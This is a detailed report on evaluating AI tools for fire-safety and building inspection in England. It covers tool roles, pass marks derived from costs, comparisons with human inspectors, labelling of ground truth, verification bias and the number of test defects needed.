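Supporters mostly want AI to assist people. Ian Moore, chief executive of the Fire Industry Association, a British trade body, described his view as "AI alongside people, not instead of" (Hoey, *FIA's Fire Future Today 2025 asks tough questions on accountability and AI*). Writing in the IFSM journal *Daedalus* (2026), Tony Fogarty, who runs a risk management company, expects sensors and predictive models to turn fire risk assessment from occasional observation into continuous analysis. He also expects AI to keep safety files up to date and interpret standards, but he still wants competent people to make the life-safety decisions. These are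 his own opinions, and the journal states that contributors do not necessarily speak for the institute.

Steve McGuirk of the Fire Sector Confederation, another British body, is more worried. He warned in the same Fire Industry Association collection that AI could create bigger problems later unless someone governs it properly, and promised meetings to shape guidelines. In *AI in Firefighting*, CTIF, the international association of fire services, accepts uses such as report writing but insists that AI must not replace human judgement or field experience.

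Johnson and Marshall make the most specific objection. They argue that confident but wrong guidance can be more dangerous than none, and that younger staff are often the keenest users but the least able to spot a wrong answer. This is a serious problem for Moore's position, because AI working "alongside" a person helps only if the person can tell when it is wrong. But inexperienced assessors also make mistakes without the tool, and nobody has published a comparison of their work with and without it.

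NFPA and UL Solutions both have commercial interests in this debate. NFPA sells subscriptions to the library that includes CASI, and UL Solutions sells safety testing. Johnson and Marshall recommend UL 3115, UL Solutions' own outline for examining products that contain AI. The outline covers intended use, human oversight and risks but is not specific to fire safety, so a tool assessed under it would still need to be tested on fire codes and real buildings.

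## Fixing the tool's role and the pass mark

Evaluators have to set a tool's pass mark before testing it, and the right mark depends on what people will do with the tool's answers. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) point out that an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development cost if nobody uses its output. (ALARP is the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable".) The same crack detector could be safe for choosing which balcony a surveyor visits first but dangerous for deciding which balconies need no visit, so a validation result applies only to a tool in a stated role.

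### Four roles

A tool that ranks buildings for inspection changes only the order of visits, provided inspectors eventually reach every building. Ranking an unsafe block too low leaves its residents waiting longer for someone to find the problem, and ranking a sound block too high takes up a day that an inspector could have spent at an unsafe one. If the money runs out halfway down the list, the tool has in effect cleared every building below that point, even if nobody meant to use it that way.

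A tool can also serve as a second check after the inspector has recorded their own findings. If the tool then misses a defect, the building is no worse off than after an ordinary inspection, as long as the inspector doesn't treat the lack of a flag as confirmation. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check if the inspector is still on site and requires a return visit if not. Frequent false alarms do more harm, because inspectors start to dismiss the correct flags too. An inspector who sees the tool's output before recording their own findings may look less carefully where it flagged nothing, so both may miss the same defect.

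When a language model drafts a report for a person to check, a miss is a hazard that the draft omits or wrongly calls satisfactory. The checker will catch it only by remembering the building or comparing the draft with the notes, and a missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong one. The owner may then receive a signed assessment that does not mention the danger. A false alarm is a recommendation to fix a fault that does not exist, so a landlord might replace sound doors while a real fault goes unrepaired.

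Clearing a building without further inspection is the most demanding role for a tool. If the tool clears an unsafe building, nobody is due to look again, and the building will be recorded as sound. A false alarm costs little, because it leads to an inspection that the owner would have paid for anyway. It is therefore acceptable for the tool to flag many sound buildings, provided it almost never misses an unsafe one. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, give the medical example of a test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 30%, which spares 30% of healthy patients further testing and misses one sick patient in a thousand.

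### Writing down the intended use

Regulators of medical software expect suppliers to state a tool's role in writing. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, covers what the software does, where its output enters the workflow, which patients it is for, who uses it, and in what setting. One example first describes software for "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes". The improved version is for trained optometrists looking for the first stage of an eye disease in adults aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. It also names the compatible scanners and gives a minimum sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 88%.

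A building owner can ask a supplier for the same kind of statement. "AI crack detection for façades" is far too vague to test. For a hypothetical drone tool, a usable version might be:

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Building types | Blocks of flats in England with exposed concrete balconies; not rendered or painted ones |
| Defect and smallest size | Cracks at least 0.5 mm wide and 50 mm long |
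| Images | Sharp photographs of dry concrete, taken square to the surface, with 0.08 mm or less per pixel |
| User | A chartered surveyor or structural engineer trained on this version |
| Decision affected | Which balconies the surveyor inspects first; the surveyor inspects all of them within 12 months |
| Unusable images | The surveyor inspects the balcony as if the tool had flagged it |
| Minimum performance | Flags 90% of balconies with such a crack and passes 70% of those without one |

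Without a minimum size, a supplier could dismiss any missed crack after the test as too fine to count. The row on unusable images is needed because a tool can also avoid misses by declining to answer. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, tested vision-language models on drone photographs of power lines and let them answer "cannot judge". One model had a miss rate of zero but declined to judge 20% of the defective items, which are also misses unless someone inspects them.

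If a medical device supplier does not fully specify which patients its product is for, MHRA assumes the widest possible group and expects evidence for all of it. A buyer of an inspection tool could treat "suitable for residential buildings" the same way and expect evidence for every type of residential building. The statement of intended use also has to change when an update adds a feature, such as when a crack detector starts naming cladding materials, and the new use needs its own test. According to Pullinger and Rowlands, the AI register that RICS requires of firms must give each system's purpose and next review date, so it is an obvious place to keep the statement.

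### How likely a defect must be to justify an inspection

Suppose the probability that a wall is unsafe is *p*. Let *C_FP* be the cost of a needless inspection (a false positive) and *C_FN* the cost of a missed defect (a false negative). If the owner inspects, the expected waste is *(1 − p) × C_FP*. If the owner does not, the expected loss is *p × C_FN*. Inspecting is the cheaper choice when

*(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN*

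Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN)*, so the owner should inspect when

*p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)*

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form of this rule, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the steps.

If, for example, a needless inspection costs £5,000 and a missed defect costs £1,000,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 1,005,000, or about 0.5%. The owner should then inspect any wall with more than about a 1 in 200 chance of being unsafe. The £1,000,000 is an average, since most unsafe walls never catch fire. It could represent a 1% chance of a fire costing £100 million in deaths, injuries and damage during the years the defect stays hidden.

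Elkan warns that every cost must be measured from the same baseline. An owner who finds a defect promptly still pays for the inspection and the repair, so *C_FN* should include only the extra loss from missing it.

Regulators can use the rule to judge whether a tool is fit to clear buildings. The hypothetical tool from the earlier scoring example cleared 59 towers, of which three, or 5%, were unsafe. That is ten times the threshold. Skipping those inspections would save £280,000 on the 56 sound towers and cost £3 million on the other three. With its specificity unchanged at 80%, the tool would need a sensitivity of about 99.1% to pass. For medium-rise blocks, of which 7% are unsafe, it would need a sensitivity of about 94.7% at the same specificity.

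The rule also requires real probabilities, and a confidence score of 0.005 doesn't mean that one in 200 walls with that score is unsafe. But Ling and Sheng note that a correct ranking is enough, because a developer can then find the best cut-off by trying several on cases with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5%, this test would need a great many walls.

### Objections to pricing lives

Most of the £1,000,000 is a price put on deaths and injuries, and people disagree on the right figure. British safety analysts often use an official value for preventing a fatality. Thomas (2019) argues that this value has lost credibility and proposes replacing it with the J-value, a measure based on actuarial and economic data. But the J-value also sets a maximum reasonable spend on safety, so it would not satisfy someone who objects to any limit.

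The calculation also adds together costs that fall on different people. The owner saves the £5,000, while the residents bear most of the risk. An owner who chooses the figures therefore has a reason to set a low cost for a missed defect. Setting that cost at £200,000 raises the threshold from 0.5% to 2.4%.

English safety law also weighs the two sides unequally. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an owner can refuse a precaution as not reasonably practicable only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument for refusing a precaution, or as a reason to undermine established good practice. Its inspectors of nuclear and other hazardous sites have used rules of thumb under which a precaution may cost twice its benefit where the risk to the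 public is low, and ten times where it is high. Whether to apply the factor of ten to flats is a matter of judgement, but doing so would cut the threshold in the example to 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

One way to avoid naming a price is to ask people how high a risk must be before they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, and explains that he in effect considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an engineer who would open up a wall only if the risk were 5% or more considers a miss 19 times as harmful as a needless inspection. A regulator could put this question to engineers and residents, and their answers would probably differ.

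A regulator could instead set a fixed minimum sensitivity, but it would also need a minimum specificity, since a tool that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. A World Health Organization meeting in 2014 chose minimums of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for tuberculosis screening tests, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission*.

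The inspection budget can determine the minimum specificity. Suppose 30 of 100 towers are unsafe, the regulator wants a sensitivity of 90%, and there is money for 40 inspections. The tool must flag 27 unsafe towers, so it can raise at most 13 false alarms among the 70 safe ones. Its specificity must therefore be at least 81%. The earlier tool, with 14 false alarms, would narrowly fail.

A fixed minimum sensitivity is easy to check and hard for an owner to manipulate. But a tool with 90% sensitivity misses three unsafe towers in every hundred it inspects if 30% are unsafe, and fewer than one if 7% are. For a tool that clears buildings, it makes more sense to limit the share of cleared buildings that turn out to be unsafe. Korevaar and colleagues describe such a limit for blood clots in the lungs. When doctors rule out a clot without a scan, they commonly require that no more than 3% of those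 patients develop one within three months, which matches the failure rate after a negative result from an established X-ray test.

### Better than whom?

People who want a tool to match a good inspector argue that residents are entitled to a competent inspection, however often they get a poor one. Di Francesco and colleagues applied the strictest version of this standard, comparing software that classifies X-ray images of welds with an inspector who never makes a mistake. For sound welds, the inspector cost £350 per image. A hybrid, in which the inspector checked only images that the software classed as showing one of the two more serious defects, cost £44. For every type of defective weld, the perfect inspector was cheapest, because the software's misses led to expensive failures. If all defect types were equally common, the hybrid was cheaper than the inspector overall only when more than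 about 84.5% of the welds were sound. The hybrid would probably compare better with a real inspector, who makes mistakes.

Supporters of comparing tools with the average inspector argue that this inspector would otherwise do the work, and that holding software to a higher standard could keep out a tool that would reduce the number of missed defects. But the profession is largely unregulated, so its average might be very low, and few people have measured it. BSI's *Built environment framework for competence of individual fire risk assessors* (2025), also known as BS 8674, defines foundation, intermediate and advanced levels of competence, so a tester could instead compare the tool with assessors at the level the building requires.

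Whichever inspector the tool is compared with, a higher detection rate proves little if the tool also raises more false alarms. In engineering inspection, detection rates can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate, according to *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026).

Where there is a backlog, the alternative to using an AI tool may be no inspection this year. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled a similar shortage of laboratory capacity for COVID-19 tests. They found that giving people a quick triage test first identified more cases, and that the gain was larger when the triage test had high specificity.

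The same reasoning applies to buildings. Suppose 70 of 1,000 blocks are unsafe and inspectors can visit only 100 this year. If they chose at random, they would find about seven unsafe blocks. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 249 blocks, and inspectors would find about 25 unsafe blocks by visiting 100 of those. A tool with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag only about 96, but 49 of them would be unsafe. The less sensitive tool is better for this year's visits. It would be worse if inspectors could visit every flagged block and would never visit the others, because it would miss 21 unsafe blocks, while the other tool would miss seven.

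Suppliers will like comparing their tools with no inspection, because almost any tool does better than that. The comparison is fair for a tool that ranks buildings for inspection, as long as the unflagged blocks stay in the queue. A tool that clears buildings should be compared with a competent inspector at the same building, because a cleared building loses an inspection it would eventually have had. A tool that gives a second opinion should be compared with the inspector working alone, and a drafting tool with the same assessor writing unaided.

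### How much worse is acceptable

A tool that saves a lot of time may be worth using even if it is slightly worse than an inspector. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance that the people setting the test will accept, and the tool passes only if the evidence rules out a larger one. Suppose inspectors find 85% of faulty fire doors and the margin is five percentage points. A tool that finds 84% in a small trial could still fail, because that result might be consistent with a true rate of 75%.

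In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. In one group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each X-ray and helped them find suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every X-ray without AI. The researchers counted the cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. They set the margin at 20%, so the rate of these cancers with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it.

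The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit, so the AI-supported method passed. With a margin of 10%, it would have failed on the same data, even though the AI group had fewer missed cancers. Researchers therefore have to fix the margin before they see any results.

For buildings, the margin means extra missed defects that residents might have to live with. A margin of five percentage points on 1,000 faulty fire doors allows 50 more to go unrepaired. A landlord could reasonably accept that if the time saved was used to inspect blocks that nobody had visited, but not if it only made the contract cheaper. Losses can also build up across updates. If each new version of a tool has to be no more than five points worse than the last, three updates could lower the sensitivity by 15 points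 without any version failing. Each version should therefore be compared with human inspectors in the same way as the first.

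## Establishing the truth to test against

Measuring the share of defects a tool finds requires knowing which defects are there. The cheapest way to find out is to have people mark up the photographs. *StructDamage* (2026) merged crack datasets from many sources and made the labels consistent by examining the images, so a crack too fine for the camera would have stayed unlabelled. But people inspecting the real structure also miss many defects.

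### How much inspectors miss

The best measurements come from bridges in the United States, where researchers have had many inspectors examine the same structure. The Federal Highway Administration ran the first large study, *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), in which 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges.

In routine inspections, inspectors rated each main part of a bridge from 0 to 9, and each part received between four and five different ratings on average. FHWA estimated that 95% of ratings would fall within two points of the average, so a part that averages 5 could get a 3 or a 7.

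Close-up inspections, which are meant to find particular defects, went worse. Inspectors examined joints with small weld cracks more than 300 times and correctly identified a crack 12 times. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 identifications. In another task, 22 teams tested a concrete deck for delamination, mostly by dragging chains over it and listening. FHWA's specialists put the delaminated share at 19%, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that. FHWA did not let the teams mark the deck, which may have made their maps less accurate.

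Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, had a more reliable record of the real cracks because they had made them themselves. They hung steel specimens about 7.6 metres up on a frame, and 30 inspectors searched the painted ones from a lifting platform. Of the 70 cracks, the average inspector found 65%, the best 86% and the worst 31%. Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that were not there, 90 on average, and those who raised more false alarms did not find more real cracks.

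The chance of finding a crack was 50% at a length of 25 mm and 90% at 140 mm. The 140 mm figure is uncertain because the longest crack in the test was 137 mm and the results were too scattered to calculate a confidence limit. Length explained only part of the variation in detection. None of the inspectors found one 83 mm crack, but 23 of the 30 found a 13 mm crack.

Fatigue cracks in steel are harder to see than spalled concrete, so these rates do not apply to façades. But they show how treating one inspector's list as the truth can distort a test. The average inspector in this trial listed 46 of the 70 real cracks and 90 false ones. A tool that copied this list, mistakes included, would score 100% against it. A perfect tool, which would report only the 70 real cracks, would appear to find 34% of the cracks (46 of 136) and to be wrong about a third of those it reported.

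### Fire risk assessors and wall appraisers

Nobody appears to have published a trial like these with fire risk assessors or external wall appraisers, so the evidence on them is mostly anecdotal.

In *Spot the difference*, Hilditch compared two fire risk assessments of the same three-storey block of 16 flats. The landlord that owned the block and the landlord that managed it each commissioned an assessment in early 2017, unaware of the other's. The visits were less than two months apart. One assessor wrote that the fire doors closed properly, with no gaps over 4 mm. The other wrote that the doors were not up to current standards, that some lacked a third hinge, and that all of them needed a survey. They also disagreed about the alarm system and whether the fire-resisting walls and floors needed checking.

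Both assessors rated the block as medium risk. A test that compared only a tool's overall rating with an assessor's would therefore have recorded perfect agreement here. One block cannot show how often this happens, and some details may have changed between the visits. The industry practice guide that IFSM published in December 2025 is meant to make assessments more consistent, but nobody has measured whether it does.

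Appraisals of external walls differ partly by design. Crowder, Butterworth and colleagues, who wrote PAS 9980, accept in *Why is PAS 9980 being misinterpreted?* (2023) that appraisals of the same building might differ significantly. They also list plain errors in reports, such as condemning a wall because it contains combustible material without considering whether fire could reach it.

The housing department reached a similar view when it reviewed appraisals of low-rise blocks in east London. According to a spokesperson quoted by the trade body FIA, the appraisals fell below the necessary standards, and the department considered none of the proposed works reasonable or proportionate. If the department was right, testers who used those appraisals as a test set would have marked a tool's correct answers as wrong.

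Better data on how often appraisers agree may be coming. In January 2026, Homes England's contract notice *Fire Risk Appraisal of External Walls (FRAEWs) Audit & Direct Appointment Providers* (2026) announced contracts with six firms to carry out appraisals and audit existing ones. If the auditors wrote down their own rating before reading the original appraiser's, Homes England could publish the first proper figures on agreement.

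### Which evidence to trust

The table ranks the usual sources of truth for what is inside a wall and whether the builder fitted it properly.

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening-up inspection | The materials and barriers at the place opened | Everything behind the panels left in place |
| 2. Laboratory test | How the sampled material burns | Missing barriers, and different products elsewhere on the wall |
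| 3. Expert panel | Visible defects, and whether the risk is tolerable | Hidden defects, and visible ones that every member overlooks |
| 4. Single inspector | Visible defects noticed on one visit | Often a third or more, if the bridge trials are any guide |
| 5. Building records | What the designer specified or the contractor ordered | Substitutions, bad workmanship and later alterations |

The best source of truth depends on the question. A laboratory test is better than opening up the wall for deciding whether a core burns, but only people can judge whether the wall's risk is tolerable. The Scottish Government's *Cladding Remediation Programme* specification asks the assessor for an expert opinion on that risk, based on what the industry knows at the time. A tester should therefore keep two labels for each wall, one for what it contains and one for whether experts judge its risk tolerable.

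Even opening-up inspections give an incomplete answer. Crowder and colleagues point out that they are costly and damage the façade, so the appraiser cannot open all of it and has to choose where to look and how often. If the builder left out cavity barriers at one place in ten, three openings at random places would miss the problem 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and ten would still miss it 35% of the time. The label "barriers present" should always come with the number and position of the openings it is based on.

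Records are the weakest source, although they are often the only one. Besides the mismatches between plans and buildings, the National Audit Office mentions incomplete records and inaccurate heights. Responding to the Scottish Government's consultation *Multi‑storey residential buildings*, the lenders' body UK Finance asked how a review of documents could reveal that a builder had swapped fire-rated panels for ordinary ones or fitted cavity barriers badly. A review can reveal such faults only if someone recorded them.

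Official lists of suspect buildings are no better as labels. After England made registration of high-rise blocks compulsory in October 2023, the Building Safety Regulator passed on 319 previously unknown buildings that might have ACM cladding. By September 2024, officials had found unsafe ACM on 16, ruled out 298 and were still investigating five. A test set that labelled all 319 as having unsafe ACM would have been wrong about at least 298 of them.

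Owners also decide which walls can be opened, and some would rather not know what is behind the panels. Those who volunteer for a test may have better-kept buildings than those who refuse. A tool's flags would then look less reliable in the test than they are in other buildings.

Repair sites are a cheaper source of opened walls. Contractors are already stripping cladding from hundreds of English blocks, and a tester could photograph each one beforehand and record what the work uncovers. These walls are useful for checking a tool's sensitivity, but almost all of them are unsafe, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. They are also the unsafe walls that people managed to identify, which are probably the easier ones to detect.

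### The misses that nobody checks

Many trials check only what the tool flagged, because opening a wall costs money and a flag seems a good reason to spend it. This produces verification bias. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 walls, of which 50 are defective:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

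The tool caught 40 of the 50 defects, so its true sensitivity is 80%. If engineers open only the 135 flagged walls, they find only the 40 defects the tool caught, and its sensitivity appears to be 100%. The result would be the same whether the tool had missed 10 defects or 200. Opening the flagged walls does show how often a flag is right, about 30% of the time, and a supplier can honestly quote that figure.

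The remedy is to open some unflagged walls as well, chosen at random. If engineers open *n* of the *N* unflagged walls and find *k* defects, the estimated sensitivity is

*flagged defects / (flagged defects + k × N / n)*

With 100 openings among the 865 unflagged walls, each defect found stands for 8.65 misses. The possible results vary widely:

| Defects found in 100 openings | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
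|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 82% |
| 2 | 23% | 70% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 61% or less |

Even after 100 expensive openings, there is a 29% chance of finding none of the ten misses and giving the tool a perfect score. The number of openings needed depends on how rare the defect is.

A tester can get more out of the same 100 openings by using the tool's confidence scores. Suppose 165 of the unflagged walls scored just below the threshold, and eight of the ten misses are among them. The tester opens 60 of those 165 at random, and 40 of the other 700. Each defect found near the threshold then represents 2.75 defective walls, and each one found in the rest represents 17.5. The chance of finding no misses falls from 29% to about 2%. This gain disappears if the misses are spread evenly regardless of score. The 40 openings among the lower-scoring walls are still essential because the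 most dangerous misses are defective walls that the tool scored as very unlikely to have a defect.

Replacing properties can bias a random sample. In the UK government's *Measures installed under SHDF Wave 2 and HUG 2*, a statistical audit of home upgrades, auditors had to replace 174 of the chosen properties and picked the substitutes at random. This stops contractors from offering their best work as substitutes. The sample will still be biased if the owners who refuse access have the worst walls, so a tester should also publish the number of refusals.

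### A labelling procedure

For visible defects, a panel usually has to establish the truth, and its members should examine the building itself where they can. In *Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks* (Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), 19 inspectors reviewed drone videos of specimens with known cracks. They detected cracks about as well as 30 hands-on inspectors, but the hands-on inspections were more accurate. If the panel sees only the same photographs as the tool, the test measures whether the tool agrees with people, which is a weaker result.

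A workable procedure would be:

1. Write a guide that defines each defect, its minimum size and its common lookalikes, and try it out on a small batch.
2. Have at least two readers examine every item separately, without seeing the tool's output, and record "present", "absent" or "unable to tell".
3. Calculate how well they agree before they discuss anything.
4. Settle disagreements with better evidence, such as a measurement or an opening, and use a third expert only where there is none.
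5. Keep everyone's original answers, and have an outsider recheck a random sample that includes items on which the readers agreed.

Farronato and colleagues saw the need for a labelling guide when several non-experts independently marked the same bridge photographs. Their agreement on which defects existed was only 25%, although their outlines of the same defect overlapped by 68%. The team then gave an outside firm written guidance, started each new type of image with a pilot of 10 to 50 pictures, and had trained staff recheck a tenth of every batch. They sent back eight of the 15 batches, in which up to 49% of the labels were false and up to 42% of the defects had no label. In the batches they finally accepted, they estimated that about 3% of the labels were false and about 4% of the defects had no label. The reviewers also worked from photographs, though, and still had the most trouble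 telling whether a dark line was a crack or a shadow.

Readers need to be chosen with care. In the UK government survey *Fire risk assessors in England*, 22% of assessors covered no more than ten buildings a year and 10% covered more than 250. Years of service are a poor substitute for a test, since detection rates fell slightly with experience in the trial by Campbell and colleagues. They recommend a practical exam for bridge inspectors, and readers could take one too, on defects whose positions the tester already knows.

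Raw agreement between readers can be misleading when defects are rare. Suppose two surveyors each examine 200 balconies and each mark 20 as cracked, but only ten of these are the same balconies. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%, though most of that agreement is about sound balconies. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p_e* is the chance agreement, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A related statistic, alpha, works with more than two readers. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a test of software that finds errors in image datasets, experts reached an alpha of 0.42 on whether a label was wrong, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. The researchers then removed each of the three experts in turn, and the ranking of the software products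 did not change. A regulator could run the same check to see whether a tool passes only because of one panel member.

Expert agreement also limits how strict a pass mark can be. In *RipBench* (2026), a set of images of dangerous sea currents, two experts each relabelled 200 of the other's pictures without seeing the original labels. Their outlines or boxes matched in 95–98% of cases when a match required an overlap of 0.5, but in only 52–68% when it required 0.75. A tool cannot sensibly be held to the stricter threshold. These figures leave out disagreements over whether a current was present, because the experts had settled that beforehand.

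Pooling several readers' findings can help, but a majority vote can miss real defects. On FHWA's concrete deck, the areas that at least one team marked as delaminated covered 69% of the surface. The areas that at least five of the 22 teams marked covered 21%, close to the true 19% and in roughly the right places. FHWA tried several cut-offs, so five may not be the right number elsewhere. On the weld cracks, a majority vote would have declared every cracked weld sound, because only seven inspectors found any cracks. When a single reader reports a serious defect, someone should go and check it rather than let the majority overrule it.

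Some items will stay doubtful. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which five radiologists looked for partial lung collapse in 500 chest X-rays. All five found it in 32 and ruled it out in 200, but they split on the other 268. A tester who dropped the split cases would be left with the easy ones. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), researchers instead recorded a probability for each label, and experts rated the ambiguous objects at around 0.4 to 0.5, roughly matching the recorded probabilities.

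For a pass-or-fail test, it is simpler to calculate the result twice, first treating the doubtful items as sound and then as defective. Suppose a tool flags 45 of 50 agreed defects and four of ten items marked "unable to tell". Its sensitivity is 90% if all ten are sound and 82% (49 of 60) if all ten are defective. If the pass mark lies between these figures, the tester has to open up the doubtful items before deciding.

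### Planted defects and synthetic images

A tester who makes the defects knows exactly what an inspection tool should find. Campbell and colleagues grew two of their three types of crack by repeatedly loading the steel in a laboratory, and cut the third, at rivet holes, with an electrically charged wire. Snyder's *Procedures to simulate fatigue cracks in steel bridge specimens* also describes how to imitate weathering and failing paint.

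The trial also showed how planted defects can distort results. Rust spread over the cracks in the unpainted specimens, whereas traffic on a real bridge would keep a crack's surface fresh. Inspectors found only 11% of these cracks, and the team abandoned the unpainted part of the trial after 11 people had taken part. On the painted steel, inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find cracks at rivet holes than other cracks of the same length, possibly because of their location or because a wire cut looks different from a natural crack. The 147 specimens also contained 70 cracks, far more than inspectors would see on a working bridge, and people who expect defects probably search harder.

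Mock-ups suit some building defects well. A landlord could fit a training corridor with fire doors with missing closers, painted-over seals and gaps of known size, and test both assessors and tools on it. Builders could make pairs of wall panels that look identical from outside, with cavity barriers in only one panel of each pair. A radar or thermal tool might tell the two apart. A tool that uses only photographs should do no better than guessing, and if it does, the panels probably differ in some visible way that the tester overlooked.

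Planting errors in paperwork costs almost nothing. A tester can leave gaps in an assessor's notes, change the date on a certificate or swap two flat numbers, then check whether a language model's draft points out the problem.

Synthetic images are cheaper still, and they let a tester change one thing at a time. The tester could draw cracks 0.2, 0.5 and 1 mm wide onto 200 photographs of walls that surveyors have confirmed are sound. Comparing the tool's answers before and after would show roughly how wide a crack must be to change them. But drawn cracks may lack the stains, broken edges and shadows of real ones, or leave digital traces that real ones never have. A tool trained on images from the same generator could learn to recognise those traces and score very well without being able to find a real crack.

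Testers should also run the tool on a smaller set of real, measured cracks and compare its detection rates on real and synthetic images at each width. If the rates are close, the synthetic images can fill in widths and lighting conditions that are scarce in the real set. Otherwise, the synthetic results should not count towards the pass mark.

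## Testing for rare and serious defects

A test set with perfect labels can still be of little use if it contains only a handful of the defects that could kill someone. By September 2024, officials had settled 314 of the 319 cases on the Building Safety Regulator's list of possible ACM high-rises. A tool that cleared every building without examining any would have been right in 298 of the settled cases, or 95%, but would have missed all 16 buildings with unsafe ACM.

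An average over several types of defect can mislead in the same way. Suppose a façade test contains 950 cracks in render and 50 loose panels that could fall on passers-by. A tool that finds 98% of the cracks and 20% of the panels has an overall sensitivity of 94%. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand which types of defect are serious and score each of those separately.

### How common unsafe buildings are

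The share of unsafe buildings on a list depends heavily on how the list was drawn up. *High Rise Flats* (Norris, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gave early results from Homes England's search of Ordnance Survey records. The National Audit Office reported on buildings covered by the government's contract with developers.

| List | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| High-rises referred as possible ACM, September 2024 | 5% (16 of 314 settled) | Confirmed unsafe ACM |
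| Ordnance Survey records checked, August to early December 2024 | About 3% (976 buildings from over 29,000 records) | Owners invited to apply for funding |
| Buildings under the developer contract, July 2024 | 32% (1,480 of 4,668) | Developer confirmed that the building needs work |

The 3% is only a rough guide to prevalence, because an invitation to apply is not a confirmed defect and one building can have several records. The minister, Norris, was asked how many buildings had joined the funding scheme because of specialist data or AI tools, but did not give either number. The 32% is a minimum, because developers were still investigating another 29% of their buildings.

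### What a flag is worth

Suppose 3% of 10,000 buildings are unsafe, and a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It finds 270 of the 300 unsafe buildings and misses 30. It also flags 10% of the 9,700 sound ones, which is 970 false alarms. Only 270 of its 1,240 flags are right, or 22%. The general formula is

*chance a flag is right = (Se × P) / (Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P))*

where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *P* is prevalence. The same tool gives very different results on lists like those above:

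| Share of buildings that are unsafe | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that a cleared building is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 32% | 81% | 5% |

A supplier who tested the tool on the developers' buildings could truthfully report that 81% of its flags were correct, but a council that bought it to search every block in the area would find that nearly four in five were wrong.

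In the example of 10,000 buildings, raising the tool's specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 97 and make 74% of its flags correct. Raising its sensitivity to 99% instead would barely change the share of correct flags, which would be 23%, but it would cut the misses from 30 to three.

At 3% prevalence, about one in 290 buildings the tool clears is unsafe. This is below the 1 in 200 at which inspection became worthwhile in the earlier cost example, so the tool would pass that limit, but it would fail the stricter limit of 1 in 2,000, which allows for gross disproportion. With the same specificity, the tool would need a sensitivity of about 98.5% to meet the stricter limit.

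### How many defects a test needs

If a tool's true sensitivity is *s*, the chance that it finds all of *n* independent defects is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *sⁿ*. A tool with a sensitivity of only 90% would find all of ten defects 35% of the time, so a perfect score on ten is weak evidence. To show a sensitivity of at least *s* with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough defects that a worse tool would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

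*sⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(s)*

For 90%, this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29. Allowing for misses raises the number quickly:

| Sensitivity to show | Defects needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

In a test planned for no misses, a single miss considerably lowers the sensitivity the test can demonstrate. Finding 28 of 29 defects shows only that a tool's sensitivity is at least about 85%. Finding 58 of 59 shows at least 92%, and finding 298 of 299 shows at least 98.4%.

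The tester also has to set the number of defects and the permitted misses before the test. If the tester added 17 more defects whenever the tool missed one of the first 29, and then applied the one-miss rule, a tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% would have two chances to pass. It would pass about 7% of the time instead of less than 5%.

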